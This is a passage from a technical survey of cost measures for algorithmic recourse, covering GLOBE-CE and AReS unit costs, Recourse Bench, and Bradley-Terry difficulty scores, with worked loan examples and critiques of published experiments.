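Suppose 2% of people in Ana's situation try to close an unused credit card, and all of them succeed. Another 40% try for a promotion, and a quarter of them get one, which is 10% of the whole group. The $-\log p$ cost is 3.9 for closing the card and 2.3 for the promotion, although closing the card takes one phone call. Ceccon and colleagues use only the success rate among those who try, and by that measure closing the card is easier.

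Success rates are also an imperfect guide, because they leave out how hard people worked to succeed and because those who expect to fail may never try. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) points out that only some refused people act on a recommendation. If the decision to act depends only on facts in the data, giving more weight to the kinds of people who rarely act can correct for this. But the decision may also depend on something the lender cannot see, such as whether a person has children to look after. If mostly people without children take evening courses, a high pass rate is weak evidence of how a parent would manage.

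A change can be rare for several ordinary reasons. People may not want it, as with closing a credit card they like having. They may also not need it. If most borrowers can get a loan without a guarantor, few will have one, yet Ana's sister might be happy to sign for her. Because guarantors are rare, the percentile shift assigns a low cost to finding one, while $-\log p$ assigns a high cost. Neither depends on whether Ana has a sister who would sign.

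Exclusion is a more serious case. Suppose 20% of male tenants and 5% of otherwise similar female tenants buy a home within a few years, because lenders have been turning women down. The $-\log p$ cost is 1.6 for the men and 3.0 for the women. Buying a home is harder for these women, but their cost would be the same if they preferred to rent, so an auditor comparing these costs could not tell the two situations apart. If lenders stopped discriminating, the women's cost would remain too high until new records replaced the old ones.

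Nor are common changes always easy. Many people take a second job when rents go up, because they have no better choice.

Even without these problems, two measures of ease taken from the same data can disagree. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (2020) tested a method that searches for profiles in well-populated regions of the data, on the view that a realistic profile should resemble those of many other people. Such a profile can still be far from the applicant's own, and on both datasets the method's plans tended to require larger percentile shifts than those of two other methods, whether measured by the largest shift or by the total.

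## Unit costs: one point per category or bin in GLOBE-CE

Unit costs require no estimate of how hard any change is. In GLOBE-CE, Ley and colleagues count one point for each change of category and one for each step between neighbouring bins of a numerical feature, then add up the points. A bin is an interval of values, such as incomes from £40,000 to £50,000. Getting a telephone and moving up two income bins therefore costs three points.

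### A distance on binned data

The rule comes from AReS, where Rawal and Lakkaraju call it featurechange. They wanted their method to prefer small changes, because it is much easier to increase income by 5,000 than by 50,000. GLOBE-CE leaves out a second AReS term, for how hard each feature is to change. AReS adds up the points over the rules in a summary, so a rule counts once however many people it applies to, while GLOBE-CE averages over people.

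For one person, the cost is

$$\text{cost}(x, x') = \sum_{k \text{ numerical}} \left|\, b_k(x'_k) - b_k(x_k) \right| \; + \sum_{k \text{ categorical}} \mathbb{1}\left[x'_k \neq x_k\right]$$

where $b_k(v)$ is the number of the bin that contains $v$, and the last term is 1 for each category that changes and 0 for each that stays the same. The first sum is an $\ell_1$ distance between bin numbers. The second is also an $\ell_1$ distance, though less obviously. Software usually stores a category as a row of zeros with a single 1, so going from "rents" to "owns" changes two entries by 1 each, and half of that total is 1. In an appendix, Rawal and Lakkaraju treat featurechange as equivalent to the distance in Wachter and colleagues' formula.

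A third-party port of Ley and colleagues' code calculates costs in this way, except that it normally counts fractions of a bin. It divides the change by the width of a bin, so a change of half a bin costs half a point. Suppose the ranges at Ana's lender start at zero and the lender divides each into ten equal bins, so an income bin is £10,000 wide. If only whole steps count, her pay rise from £40,000 to £46,000 costs nothing, because both incomes are in the same bin, but a rise from £49,000 to £51,000 costs 1 point. With fractions, the two rises cost 0.6 and 0.2 points.

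When fractions count, ten equal bins give each numerical change exactly ten times its range-scaled $\ell_1$ cost. Ana's plans keep the order they had under that distance, with the pay rise first. But changing a category now costs less relative to numerical changes. Under the range-scaled distance, going from renting to owning a home costs as much as moving across the whole £100,000 range of incomes. Under unit costs, it costs as much as a £10,000 pay rise. With twenty bins it would cost as much as a £5,000 rise, so the number of bins acts as a feature weight.

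### Equal intervals or deciles

Ley and colleagues describe their bins both as ten intervals of equal width and as deciles, which each contain a tenth of the people. The two descriptions match if people are spread evenly over the range, but incomes are not evenly spread.

Suppose the applicants at another lender earn between £10,000 and £210,000, so ten equal bins are each £20,000 wide. Most applicants earn far less than the highest earner, and the decile boundaries are at £16,000, £20,000, £24,000, £28,000, £32,000, £37,000, £44,000, £55,000 and £80,000. If fractions of a bin count, a pay rise of £8,000 has the following costs.

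| Pay rise | Cost with equal intervals | Cost with deciles |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 to £28,000 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| £44,000 to £52,000 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| £80,000 to £88,000 | 0.40 | 0.06 |

The choice between equal intervals and deciles can change the recommendation. If an applicant on £20,000 could get the loan with either the pay rise or a telephone, the pay rise has the lower cost under equal intervals and the telephone has the lower cost under deciles. The choice can also change the result of an audit. Suppose the refused applicants in one group all earn £20,000, those in another all earn £80,000, and each needs to earn £8,000 more. An auditor using equal intervals will find no recourse bias, while one using deciles will find a gap of 1.94 points.

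The port stores a single bin width for each feature, which works for equal intervals but not for deciles, whose widths differ. The experiments therefore probably used equal intervals. With deciles, unit costs would closely resemble Ustun and colleagues' percentile costs, since each step would be ten percentile points.

It isn't obvious which version is better. Google's *Numerical data*, a guide to preparing data for machine learning, notes that bins with equal numbers of examples can be useful when data is skewed, but the guide is meant to help a model predict well, not to measure effort. In *Distributional Counterfactual Explanations With Optimal Transport*, Cao, Nilsson and colleagues (2024) criticise the assumption that a step costs the same everywhere in a feature's range, and argue that it should be easier to move a value near the median than an extreme one. Deciles tend to make a change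 of fixed size cost more near the median, because bins are narrower where people are crowded together and a given pay rise crosses more of them. Cao and colleagues offer no evidence about effort for their view, and there is none for deciles either.

### One direction, scaled for each person

GLOBE-CE finds one direction of change, $\delta$, for a whole group and gives each person $i$ their own multiplier, $k_i$, making their new profile $x_i + k_i \delta$. The port tries 1,000 evenly spaced multipliers, starting from zero and normally stopping where the model accepts about 99.9% of the group. A person's cost is the lowest cost of any multiplier at which the model accepts them.

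Ten applicants at Ana's lender fall short by 1 to 10 points. With a direction of £1,000 more income, their multipliers range from 1 to 10 and their unit costs from 0.1 to 1.0.

Categories can't change gradually, so GLOBE-CE needs a rule for when they switch. The direction adds an amount to each option of a category, and GLOBE-CE picks the option with the highest total. Suppose the direction also adds 0.25 to "has a telephone". An applicant without one starts with 1 for "no" and 0 for "yes", so the answer switches to "yes" when $0.25k$ is greater than 1, which means the multiplier $k$ must be above 4. The four applicants closest to approval only have to earn more. The other six also have to get a telephone, which adds one point to each of their costs.

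### Why a low average cost can mislead

Ley and colleagues compared GLOBE-CE with AReS on the HELOC data, which describe applicants for credit lines secured on their homes. With a neural network as the lender's model, AReS covered 5.4% of refused people at an average cost of 1.0, and GLOBE-CE covered 93% at an average cost of 4.3.

Each average includes only the people whose decision the method reversed, so AReS's much lower average does not show that its plans are easier. A method that helps only those who were nearly accepted will have a low average. Among the ten applicants at Ana's lender, a method that gets only the first one accepted has an average cost of 0.1. A method that gets nine of them accepted has an average cost of 0.5, even though its plan for the first applicant is the same.

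One way to compare the HELOC results fairly is to assign a cost $C$ to being left without a plan and average over everyone:

$$\text{AReS: } 0.054 \times 1.0 + 0.946\,C \qquad\qquad \text{GLOBE-CE: } 0.93 \times 4.3 + 0.07\,C$$

The two are equal when $C$ is about 4.5. AReS is better only if having no plan is barely worse than an average GLOBE-CE plan, which is unlikely for someone who needs the credit.

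The comparison favours GLOBE-CE in one respect, because AReS has to use fixed rules. Readers can see from those rules how much an applicant would have to do, which they cannot see from GLOBE-CE's direction alone.

Cao and colleagues reran both methods on HELOC and on COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants and whether they reoffended. They averaged the results over ten runs.

| Test | AReS coverage | AReS average cost | GLOBE-CE coverage | GLOBE-CE average cost |
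|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, neural network | 1.9% | 0.04 | 96.2% | 3.35 |
| HELOC, support vector machine | 3.8% | 0.58 | 100% | 3.60 |
| HELOC, radial basis function network | 5.8% | 0.05 | 3.8% | 3.30 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 10.3% | 6.16 | 100% | 0.79 |

The first row agrees well with Ley and colleagues' result. The AReS average of 0.04 is strange, since a move to another bin or category should cost at least 1. Such a low average suggests that it includes people whose profiles the rules left unchanged, at a cost of zero. Cao and colleagues exclude results with coverage of 80% or less when they name the best method, because any method can lower its costs by covering fewer people. The third row shows that GLOBE-CE can fail under a different type of model, where it covered almost nobody.

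Cao and colleagues also tested their own method, Discount, which changes the profiles of a whole group while keeping their overall distribution close to the original. On HELOC with the neural network, it covered 98.1% of people at an average unit cost of 22.9, nearly seven times that of GLOBE-CE. GLOBE-CE was designed to keep unit costs low, whereas Discount had no access to them. GLOBE-CE did far worse when Cao and colleagues measured the percentage by which each method shifted values at different points of each feature's distribution. In the lowest 15% of the distribution, the average shift was 102% for GLOBE-CE and 8% for Discount, and in the highest 15% it was 231% and 6%.

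The COMPAS result shows that a low unit cost can make a plan look easy when no defendant could act on it. GLOBE-CE reversed every decision at an average cost of 0.79, less than the cost of changing one category. It did so by raising the average time that defendants had served by 1,729%, to about 18 times the original figure. The unit cost was probably low because a few defendants had served very long periods, which would make equal intervals so wide that even a huge relative increase fits inside one. Percentages can also exaggerate a change, since a small increase from a value near zero is a large percentage.

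### The case for and against unit costs

The main advantage of unit costs is that other people can check them. Anyone who knows the bins can work out the cost of a plan by hand. Ley and colleagues have also published their code, datasets and models, along with an improved version of AReS.

The code is worth checking even for a rule this simple. For features that the user has declared to be ordered steps, the third-party port adds up the steps across all such features before taking the absolute value, so two steps up in one feature and two steps down in another cost nothing. This error is easy to miss because the port treats no features this way by default. The default for numerical features is more dangerous. If the user doesn't supply bin widths, each unit costs one point, and Ana's pay rise costs 6,000 points.

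Unit costs are also easy to recognise as a convention, because every category has a cost of 1. Detailed feature weights can look like knowledge even when nobody has any evidence for them. The main AReS experiments, for instance, used random numbers in place of expert judgements.

They are also fairly safe when the groups in an audit need the same kind of change. If refused people in one group need to move up two income bins and those in another need to move up four, the second group has the higher cost, regardless of how hard it is to move up a bin compared with getting a telephone. This assumes that each move up a bin is equally hard, which the decile example puts in doubt.

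When plans involve different features, unit costs are much harder to defend, because a new telephone costs as much as a new job. One summary that AReS produced from the German credit data includes a rule that unmarried women who don't own a house should get married and own one. These two changes of category cost 2 points, the same as getting a telephone and finding a guarantor.

The cost also depends on how a dataset records a fact. Suppose a lender records jobs as unskilled, skilled or management. Going from unskilled to management costs 1 if these are unordered categories and 2 if they are ordered steps, although the person has to do the same thing in both cases.

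Rawal and Lakkaraju's second term was meant to account for such differences between features. Ley and colleagues left it out, which gave every category the same weight. They have no better evidence for equal weights than for unequal ones, and it is certainly wrong to weight a telephone and a job equally.

### Plain distances in Recourse Bench

Researchers still mostly evaluate recourse with unweighted distances, which ignore how hard each feature is to change. In *Recourse Bench* (June 2026), Ahmed and colleagues cover about 200 combinations of method, dataset and model, with up to 50 refused people in each. They report sparsity, Euclidean distance, how often a method succeeds, how close the new profile is to real ones, and how long the program takes, none of which measures effort.

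One of the 27 methods, EMC-COLS, is designed to find plans with a low cost to the particular user when that user's cost function is uncertain. The benchmark scores it with the same distances as the other methods, and these don't measure that cost. On credit data with a neural network, EMC-COLS changed 2.9 columns on average and moved people a distance of 0.521. CoGS scored better on both measures, changing 1.3 columns and moving people 0.416, though it failed for 2% of people.

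Low coverage can make a method look better than it is here as well. With a neural network on the COMPAS data, the three shortest average distances were 0.070, 0.073 and 0.089, from Wachter and colleagues' method, FACE and PROBE, which failed for 26%, 16% and 32% of people. The shortest average distance from a method that succeeded for everyone was 0.191. The published averages are consistent with leaving out the failed cases. The success rates are printed beside the distances, but unlike in the GLOBE-CE comparison, no minimum coverage is suggested.

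Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that such distances are "proxies for true actionability" and that a full assessment often needs studies with people. Yet they call a plan that changes one feature in the COMPAS data "a single, highly actionable change". In their version of the data, age, race and sex stay fixed but criminal history can change. The single change may therefore be to have fewer past offences, which no defendant can achieve.

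## Bradley-Terry costs from expert comparisons: AReS

AReS has a second cost term, featurecost, so that a new job can cost more than a new telephone. The term uses one number per feature to represent how hard that feature is to change. Rawal and Lakkaraju proposed calculating these numbers from experts' judgments of which of two features is harder to change.

### Why AReS asks for comparisons

An expert can easily judge that raising an income is harder than opening a bank account, but would struggle to say how many times harder. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons*, make the same point about changing an address and changing an income. Similarly, some schools have teachers pick the better of two essays instead of giving each a mark, because people judge relative quality better than absolute quality, according to Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues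 (2026) in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*. That advantage may not carry over to recourse, because a teacher can read both essays, while a loan officer has to imagine how hard each change would be for somebody else.

Comparisons also allow for disagreement among experts, because the data include the share on each side of a pair. Rawal and Lakkaraju expected experts to agree about some pairs and differ about others, such as increasing income and buying a car.

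AReS needs a way to turn comparisons into numbers because a ranking of the features would not be enough. If income is harder to change than savings, and savings are harder to change than credit cards, the ranking still doesn't show whether changing both savings and cards takes more effort than changing income alone. That depends on how much harder each feature is to change than the next.

### The Bradley-Terry model

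The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929 to rate players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. It gives each player a score and predicts the result of a game from the two players' scores. In AReS the players are features, and a feature wins when an expert judges it harder to change. If feature $i$ has the difficulty score $\beta_i$, then

$$P(i \text{ harder than } j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

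The second form shows that only the gap between the two scores matters. A gap of 0 means that the experts are evenly split. With a gap of 1, about 73% of them choose the feature with the higher score, and with a gap of 2, about 88% do. Turning the formula around gives the gap as the logarithm of the odds:

$$\beta_i - \beta_j = \ln \frac{P(i \text{ harder than } j)}{P(j \text{ harder than } i)}$$

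The model assumes that one number per feature can explain every comparison. Twenty features form 190 pairs, each of which could have its own probability, but the model has only 19 free parameters because only the differences between the numbers matter. In general, $n$ features form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and the model has $n-1$ free parameters (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). Having so few parameters makes small surveys useful, because answers comparing income with savings and savings with cards also contain information about income and cards. But the model cannot represent a cycle in which income usually beats savings, savings usually beat cards and cards usually beat income.

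### Fitting three features

Suppose 100 experts compare each pair of three features. These counts are invented.

| Comparison | First judged harder | Second judged harder |
|---|---|---|
| Income or savings | 73 | 27 |
| Savings or cards | 73 | 27 |
| Income or cards | 88 | 12 |

Write $w_{ij}$ for the number of experts who judged $i$ harder than $j$. The likelihood is the probability that the model gives to all these answers together, treating each answer as independent:

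$$L(\beta) = \prod_{i \neq j} \left( \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}} \right)^{w_{ij}}$$

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make $L$ as large as possible. At that point, each feature has won exactly as many comparisons as the model predicts for it. No formula gives the scores directly, but Zermelo found a way to approach them in steps. Let $s_i = e^{\beta_i}$ be the strength of feature $i$, $w_i$ its total number of wins, and $n_{ij}$ the number of times that experts compared $i$ with $j$. Each step replaces the current strengths with

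$$s_i' = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij} / (s_i + s_j)}$$

Income has 161 wins, savings 100 and cards 39. If every strength starts at 1, the denominator is 100 for each feature, so the first step gives strengths of 1.61, 1.00 and 0.39. The second gives 1.82, 0.91 and 0.32, and the strengths settle in the ratio 7.3 to 2.7 to 1. Taking logarithms and setting cards to 0 gives scores of about 1 for savings and 2 for income. The invented counts are rounded from a model with those scores, so the scores predict the percentages in the table almost exactly, a closer fit than real answers would give.

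*Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) gives a rule that reaches the same result as Zermelo's but faster, which is useful for a large survey. In simulations with 1,000 players, it took 12 steps on average, compared with 1,270 for Zermelo's. With a few dozen features, either is practically instant.

### When the answers leave the scores open

Suppose instead that all the experts judge cards easier than both other features. Lowering the score for cards then always increases the likelihood, so the best score is minus infinity. Finite scores exist only if, however the features are divided into two groups, each group contains a feature that some expert judged harder than a feature in the other group. If this condition holds, Zermelo's steps lead to the same strengths from any positive starting values, apart from a common multiple, as *Convergence analysis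 of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) explains.

Surveys about recourse will often break the condition because some comparisons are obvious. Hardly anyone would judge closing a credit card harder than getting a university degree. A survey may also leave out many of the 190 pairs. Jayasinghe and colleagues warn that scores can become unstable when comparisons are few or poorly connected.

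The usual remedy is a prior, an assumption about which scores are plausible before anyone answers. The fit then maximises the likelihood multiplied by the prior, which gives the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. The prior that Newman recommends has the same effect as adding two imaginary comparisons for each feature, one win and one loss, against a feature of average difficulty. These comparisons connect all the features and keep every score finite.

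AReS also uses MAP estimates, but Rawal and Lakkaraju don't specify the prior. In their 2024 paper, they choose MAP because the maximum-likelihood scores may not be unique, and then assume uniform priors. A uniform prior over all possible scores would not make them unique, because, as Newman points out, MAP with that prior is equivalent to maximum likelihood. A uniform prior over a limited range would keep the scores finite, but they could still all move up or down together within that range.

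The choice of prior can also affect the gaps. *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons* (Whelan, 2017) sets four requirements for a good prior, one of which is that swapping wins and losses should make no difference. Comparisons in AReS record which feature is harder to change, while those in the 2024 paper record which is easier, and the paper then reverses the sign of the scores. With a prior that treats wins and losses differently, the same opinions could therefore lead to different costs. A normal distribution for each score meets all four requirements.

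### How AReS uses the scores

AReS searches for a set of rules $R$ that maximises

$$\lambda_1 \left[U_1 - \text{incorrect}(R)\right] + \lambda_2\, \text{cover}(R) + \lambda_3 \left[U_3 - \text{featurecost}(R)\right] + \lambda_4 \left[U_4 - \text{featurechange}(R)\right]$$

The first term penalises rules that fail to reverse a refusal, and the second rewards rules that apply to many refused people. Featurecost adds up the difficulty scores of the features that each rule changes, and featurechange adds up the unit costs. The constants $U_1$, $U_3$ and $U_4$ are upper limits that keep the terms from becoming negative. In the experiments, a summary could have at most 20 rules, seven conditions per rule and ten subgroups. Finding the best summary would take too long, so AReS uses an approximate search. With three limits on the summary, as here, the search is guaranteed to reach at least about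 19% of the highest possible value.

The weight $\lambda_3$ sets how much difficulty counts relative to the other terms. Rawal and Lakkaraju started all four weights at 100 and lowered them one at a time, testing the rules on a small part of the data. They stopped when the rules covered fewer than 95% of people, when more than 2% of people matched several rules, or when the rules failed for more than 15% of refused people. None of these tests measures difficulty, so its importance in the final summary depends on the coverage and accuracy of the rules.

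### What happens when AReS adds up the scores

The model uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes none of its predictions, and the experts' answers cannot determine that constant. This is harmless when rating chess players, but AReS adds the scores together, so its totals depend on the constant.

With scores of 0 for cards, 1 for savings and 2 for income, a plan that changes cards and savings has a feature cost of 1, and a plan that changes income has a feature cost of 2. If 5 is added to every score, the first plan costs 5 + 6 = 11 and the second costs 7, so the plan that changes income now costs less. The model still predicts that 73% of experts will judge income harder to change than savings.

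Adding a constant $c$ raises the cost of a plan by $c$ for each feature it changes. Plans that change the same number of features keep their order, but the order of other plans can depend on $c$. In this example, it switches at $c = 1$. A very large constant effectively turns featurecost into a count of changed features, which is a measure of sparsity. Because AReS adds up the costs of all its rules, a large constant also favours summaries with fewer rules.

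A routine setting in the fitting software can produce exactly this kind of shift. For its MAP estimates, AReS cites the method of Caron and Doucet (2010), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models*. They give each strength a gamma prior, a bell-like curve over positive numbers with a long right tail, controlled by two settings, $a$ and $b$. Their version of Zermelo's step is

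$$s_i' = \frac{a - 1 + w_i}{b + \sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij} / (s_i + s_j)}$$

A best set of strengths is certain to exist when $a$ is greater than 1 and $b$ is greater than 0, as *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) notes. Multiplying both sides by the denominator and adding up over all $K$ features makes the experts' answers cancel out, which leaves

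$$\sum_i s_i = \frac{K(a-1)}{b}$$

The overall level of the strengths therefore comes only from the prior. With the invented counts, $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the scores for cards, savings and income are about −1.3, −0.3 and 0.7, so changing both cards and savings has a lower cost than changing income. With $b = 0.01$, the gaps between the scores stay the same, but the scores rise to about 3.3, 4.3 and 5.3, and changing income has the lower cost. An analyst who treats $b$ as a technical detail could reverse the recommendation without noticing.

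### Fixing the constant or adding up strengths

One possible fix is to choose the scores' additive constant deliberately. Fang and colleagues list two common conventions, which are to make the scores sum to zero or to set one chosen feature's score to zero. Both work for predicting comparisons, but neither is a safe basis for costs.

If the scores add up to zero, they become −1 for cards, 0 for savings and 1 for income. Closing a card then has a negative cost, so changing both cards and income costs less than changing income alone. This breaks the rule that a larger change must not cost less than a smaller one. The 2024 paper has a similar problem because it defines a feature's cost as minus its ease score. The simulated ease scores lie between 0 and 1, so if the costs were added up, every extra change would lower the total.

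Setting the easiest feature's cost to zero avoids negative costs, but it implies that changing that feature takes no effort. A sound anchor needs outside information, such as an expert's opinion that changing income takes about as much effort as changing cards and savings together. In this example, that opinion would fix the constant at 1. However, the expert would have to make one judgement about amounts, which is the kind of judgement AReS was designed to avoid.

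The other repair is to add up the strengths, $e^{\beta}$, instead of the scores. Adding a constant to every score multiplies every strength by the same number, which leaves the order of the plans unchanged.

| Numbers that are added up | Cards | Savings | Income | Plan changing cards and savings | Plan changing income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Scores plus 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 11 | 7 |
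| Scores that add up to zero | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Strengths | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| Strengths after adding 5 to the scores | 148 | 403 | 1,097 | 552 | 1,097 |

Strengths also have a natural zero. If experts compared each change with doing nothing, they would all judge the change harder. The score for doing nothing would therefore be minus infinity, which corresponds to a strength of zero.

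This repair assumes that the odds of an expert judging one feature harder to change than another equal the ratio of the efforts the two changes take. If nine experts in ten judge income harder than cards, changing income must take nine times the effort of changing cards. The repair also assumes that the efforts of separate changes add up. Caron and Doucet describe a version of the model for teams that adds the members' strengths. Applied to recourse plans, it predicts that about 67% of experts would judge changing income harder than changing both cards and savings. A survey could test that prediction, whereas the usual sum of scores gives no definite prediction until someone chooses the constant.

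### Agreement is not effort

Even with the constant settled, the gap between two features' scores measures how consistently experts agree on which is harder to change. If nine out of ten experts pick the same feature, the gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. If 99 out of 100 do, it is about 4.6. If all of them do, the gap is unbounded unless the model includes a prior.

Experts can all agree on which of two changes is harder even when the difference is tiny. Closing two credit cards is more trouble than closing one, for example, but the difference may be a single phone call. If experts are evenly split on whether it is harder to get a degree or to double one's income, the Bradley-Terry model gives both the same score, even if one takes most people years longer.

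A prior keeps the gap finite, but the size of the gap then depends on how many people answered. With Newman's prior and two features, the gap is about 2.8 if ten experts all agree and about 4.8 if 100 do. The extra 90 experts make it more certain which feature is harder, and that certainty would enter AReS as additional difficulty.

The gap could still measure effort if each expert perceives a feature's difficulty as its true value plus a random error, and the errors follow the same distribution for every feature. If that distribution is the Gumbel, which is roughly bell-shaped, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry model. The scores then measure difficulty in units of the experts' typical error, so more careful experts produce larger gaps even when the work is the same.

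Adding up strengths does not solve this problem. Suppose less careful experts judge income harder to change than savings only 60% of the time, savings harder than cards 60% of the time, and income harder than cards 69% of the time. The scores for cards, savings and income are then about 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and the strengths are about 1, 1.5 and 2.2. Changing cards and savings now costs 2.5, more than the 2.2 for changing income, even though only the experts' consistency has changed.

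### One score for everyone

Experts may also disagree because they have different applicants in mind. Suppose one expert ranks the features from hardest to easiest as income, savings, cards; a second as savings, cards, income; and a third as cards, income, savings. Two of the three judge income harder than savings, two judge savings harder than cards, and two judge cards harder than income. Each feature wins three of its six comparisons, so the model gives all three the same score, although none of the experts thinks they are equally hard. If each expert is right about a different kind of applicant, the scores are wrong for all three kinds.

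Real people rank features differently from one another. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) asked 20 online workers to choose between plans for imaginary loan applicants and to explain their choices. One participant ranked credit score next to loan amount, while another put those two features at opposite ends of the ranking.

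A single score also ignores the starting value and the size of the change. In a follow-up with 41 people, one participant would not accept any plan that required a credit score above 780, because passing that point would take years of on-time payments. Another said raising their income by more than 20% would mean changing jobs. For these people, a change becomes much harder past a certain point. An expert who answers "income or savings?" has to imagine an amount for each, and different experts may imagine different amounts.

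AReS does account for the size of a change through featurechange, but it adds this term to the difficulty score instead of multiplying the two. If the two terms have equal weight and the difficulty scores are 0 for cards and 2 for income, moving income by one bin costs 2 + 1 = 3 and moving cards by one bin costs 0 + 1 = 1. For moves of nine bins, the costs are 11 and 9. Difficulty is therefore a fixed amount added once, and each further bin costs the same for income as for cards. Multiplying the number of bins by feature weights of 3 and 1 would keep income three times as costly as cards for moves of any size.

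AReS double counts costs when features are linked. If Ana saves part of a pay rise, her income and savings both go up. AReS gives a plan that lists both changes a cost of 2 + 1 = 3, even though she only had to work for the pay rise.

Some features, such as race and national origin, can't change. Rawal and Lakkaraju acknowledge in the 2024 paper that people would struggle to say which of these two is harder to modify. With a prior, the model gives even these features finite scores, but a finite score, like a large feature weight, can't replace a hard constraint.

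### The experiments

Rawal and Lakkaraju tested AReS on three datasets: COMPAS (7,214 defendants), the German credit data, and a set of 18,876 defendants seeking bail. They used half of each dataset to train the models that made the decisions and the other half to build and test the recourse plans.

Recourse accuracy is what Ley and colleagues call coverage. Mean feature cost is the sum of difficulty scores, averaged over the people for whom the plan worked. The comparison included FACE, which looks for a path through well-populated regions of the data, and Ustun and colleagues' method, which needs a linear model. To apply that method to more complex models, Rawal and Lakkaraju fitted linear models to them, either around each person or for groups of similar people.

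| Model and dataset | AReS accuracy | Highest accuracy of another method | AReS mean feature cost | Lowest mean feature cost of another method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, COMPAS | 99.4% | 99.4% | 2.83 | 3.42 |
| Neural network, German Credit | 78.2% | 50.3% | 2.23 | 2.48 |
| Neural network, bail | 96.8% | 92.2% | 2.45 | 2.90 |
| Random forest, COMPAS | 72.4% | 65.9% | 2.52 | 4.48 |
| Random forest, German Credit | 39.9% | 31.3% | 1.09 | 1.35 |
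| Random forest, bail | 97.1% | 92.4% | 1.78 | 2.87 |
| Logistic regression, COMPAS | 99.5% | 100% | 4.02 | 5.41 |
| Logistic regression, German Credit | 99.6% | 100% | 1.28 | 1.69 |
| Logistic regression, bail | 100% | 100% | 6.45 | 7.35 |

AReS had the lowest mean feature cost in all nine tests and in nine more with other types of model. The accuracy results are impressive because AReS has to cover everyone with at most 20 rules, while the other methods make a separate plan for each person. Accuracy also doesn't depend on the difficulty scores being right, since it can be checked by running the model on the changed profiles.

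The cost results are much weaker evidence. Rawal and Lakkaraju simulated the comparisons instead of asking experts. They drew a random probability for every pair of features, so a feature that nobody can change was as likely as any other to come out as the easiest to change. The results therefore show that AReS can keep a given set of costs low, but not that its plans take less effort. The comparison with FACE and Ustun and colleagues' method also favours AReS, which minimises these costs directly, whereas the other two were designed to minimise other things.

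Random probabilities also imitate expert opinion poorly. If each one is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, on average a quarter of all sets of three features will form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), which the Bradley-Terry model cannot represent. The fitted scores will also be close together, because each feature wins about half of its comparisons. With 20 features, a typical score would be only about 0.25 from the average. Unless the constant were small, the feature cost of a plan would then depend mostly on how many features it changed.

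The constant could change which method has the lowest mean cost. Rawal and Lakkaraju report neither the constant nor the average number of features that each method changed. Suppose that, for the neural network on COMPAS, AReS changed two features on average and its closest rival changed three. Subtracting 1 from every score would lower AReS's mean cost from 2.83 to 0.83 and the rival's from 3.42 to 0.42, so the rival would have the lower mean cost. A larger constant would instead increase AReS's lead.

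Later researchers who adopted the method did not survey experts either. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), which introduced a method called ROAR, simulated its comparisons by the same procedure. In *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse*, Harris, Talwalkar and colleagues (2021) studied how a lender could recommend actions without revealing its model. They needed costs for four actions, such as reducing the number of payments with a high utilisation ratio, and invented the expert comparisons, which they describe as "purely synthetic".

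Their results also show how easily scores and strengths get mixed up. Their formula puts the cost in the exponent, as AReS does, but the costs they report fit the invented answers only as strengths. In one set of answers, the first action was judged harder in 24 of 30 comparisons. The reported costs predict 24.0 if read as strengths, but 17.6 if put in the exponent. The four costs also add up to 1, a common way to fix the scale of strengths. In effect, Harris and colleagues used the second repair, though they don't present it as one.

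A real survey does not need to be large. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite an analysis of 101 sets of comparative judgements in education, which suggested that about ten comparisons per item are generally enough for a reliable scale. Because each comparison covers two items, 20 features would need about 100 comparisons, which a few loan officers could complete in an afternoon.

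## Bradley-Terry costs from people's choices between whole plans

AReS uses experts' answers about single features and applies them to everyone. In 2024, Rawal and Lakkaraju proposed asking the people who need recourse to choose between two whole plans at a time, but they tested the idea only in simulations. A year later, Choudhury and colleagues tried it with 41 people and fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices.

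### Asking about plans

Rawal and Lakkaraju imagine a 28-year-old who lives in a city, has an income of \$2,000 and has asked to borrow \$12,000. One plan is to borrow \$10,000 and apply again at 31. The other is to move to the suburbs and raise their income to \$3,000. Survey respondents say which plan would be easier.

People can probably choose between whole plans more sensibly than they can compare two features. Workable plans don't involve changing features that cannot change, such as race and national origin, so respondents never have to consider those changes. Plans also state amounts, so respondents don't have to guess the size of a pay rise.

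The drawback is that a choice between plans gives less information about each feature. Someone who prefers the first plan may like the smaller loan but dread the three-year wait, or may not mind waiting at all.

### Why a ranking of features is not enough

A simpler survey would have each applicant rank the features from easiest to hardest. Rawal and Lakkaraju prove that such a ranking cannot always identify the easier plan.

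Their scores measure ease instead of difficulty. The strength of feature $f$, $s_f$, is therefore an ease value, and the probability that someone judges $f$ easier to change than $g$ is $s_f/(s_f + s_g)$. For a plan $R_1$ that changes $m$ features and a plan $R_2$ that changes $n$ others, they average this probability over all the pairs:

$$P(R_1 \text{ easier than } R_2) = \frac{1}{mn} \sum_{f \in R_1} \sum_{g \in R_2} \frac{s_f}{s_f + s_g}$$

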